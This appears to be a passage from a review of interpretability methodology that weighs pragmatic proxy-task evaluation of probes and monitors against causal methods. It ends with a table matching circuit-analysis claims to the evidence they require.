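Some researchers want to apply the standard for monitors to the whole field. Nanda and colleagues propose judging methods by their success on well-chosen proxy tasks. Their proposal belongs to pragmatic interpretability, which Barez and colleagues list as one of six research orientations, alongside an "ambitious" one that aims for a complete understanding of mechanisms.

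Two points support the proposal. Researchers often report scores such as reconstruction error and sparsity instead, but these reveal little about what a model has learned. Methods with no settled account of the mechanism have also produced useful results. Joshi and colleagues themselves mention concepts from a chess program that helped grandmasters improve, and directions that make a model refuse requests.

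Their objection is that a method can succeed on the proxy for reasons that don't hold elsewhere, as with the probe that detects weapons. Joshi and colleagues argue that if researchers state the assumptions behind a claim, they can see which assumption to check and what failure to expect if it is false.

They also think that some goals require more knowledge of the representation than others. Classifying inputs requires knowing it only up to an invertible affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift), because a flat boundary between two classes stays flat under such a transformation. Steering a model requires separating the part of the activation that carries the concept from everything else, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires finding the individual element. They therefore concede a good deal to the pragmatists about monitors.

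The causal reply is weaker if it means that only interventions generalise. Joshi and colleagues' own list of failures includes edits to a model's knowledge that revert when the question is paraphrased, and steering vectors that are badly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. Both methods had passed causal tests on the original prompts. An intervention shows an effect on the inputs tested, and extending the result to others takes further assumptions or data.

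The choice between correlational and causal methods depends on whether researchers can test the conditions that matter. A company that can collect realistic requests in new domains can measure its monitor on them, which is enough for a pragmatist. But nobody can collect examples of behaviour that a model has never shown, or of situations that will arise only after its release. Predictions about these cases have to come from knowing what the model's behaviour depends on.

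### Claims and the evidence they need

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to match each claim to evidence from the right rung of Pearl's ladder. For the claims that are common in circuit analysis, the least evidence that would do is roughly this:

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| This feature is active on legal texts | Recorded activations on new texts, both legal and not |
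| This layer contains the subject's number | A probe that works on new inputs and beats its controls |
| The network learned to represent it | The same probe, compared with probes on untrained copies of the network |
| This probe can serve as a monitor | Its error rates at a fixed threshold, on inputs like those it will meet in use |
| This head formed when the ability appeared | Closely spaced snapshots from training |
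| This head may matter for the answer | A gradient estimate or a direct contribution to the logits |
| The answer depends on this head, on these prompts | A patch with a realistic value that changes the answer |
| The answer doesn't depend on this head | Noising and denoising, alone and together with possible backups |
| This head acts through that one | Path patching between the two |
| These heads are enough for the behaviour | Ablation of everything else, including the other edges, with errors measured prompt by prompt |
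| This head carries the position of the name | Swaps for which rival variables predict different answers, on new inputs |
| Training depends on this mechanism | Training runs with the mechanism suppressed or altered |
| This is *the* mechanism | Evidence for each part, and tests that rule out the rival circuits |
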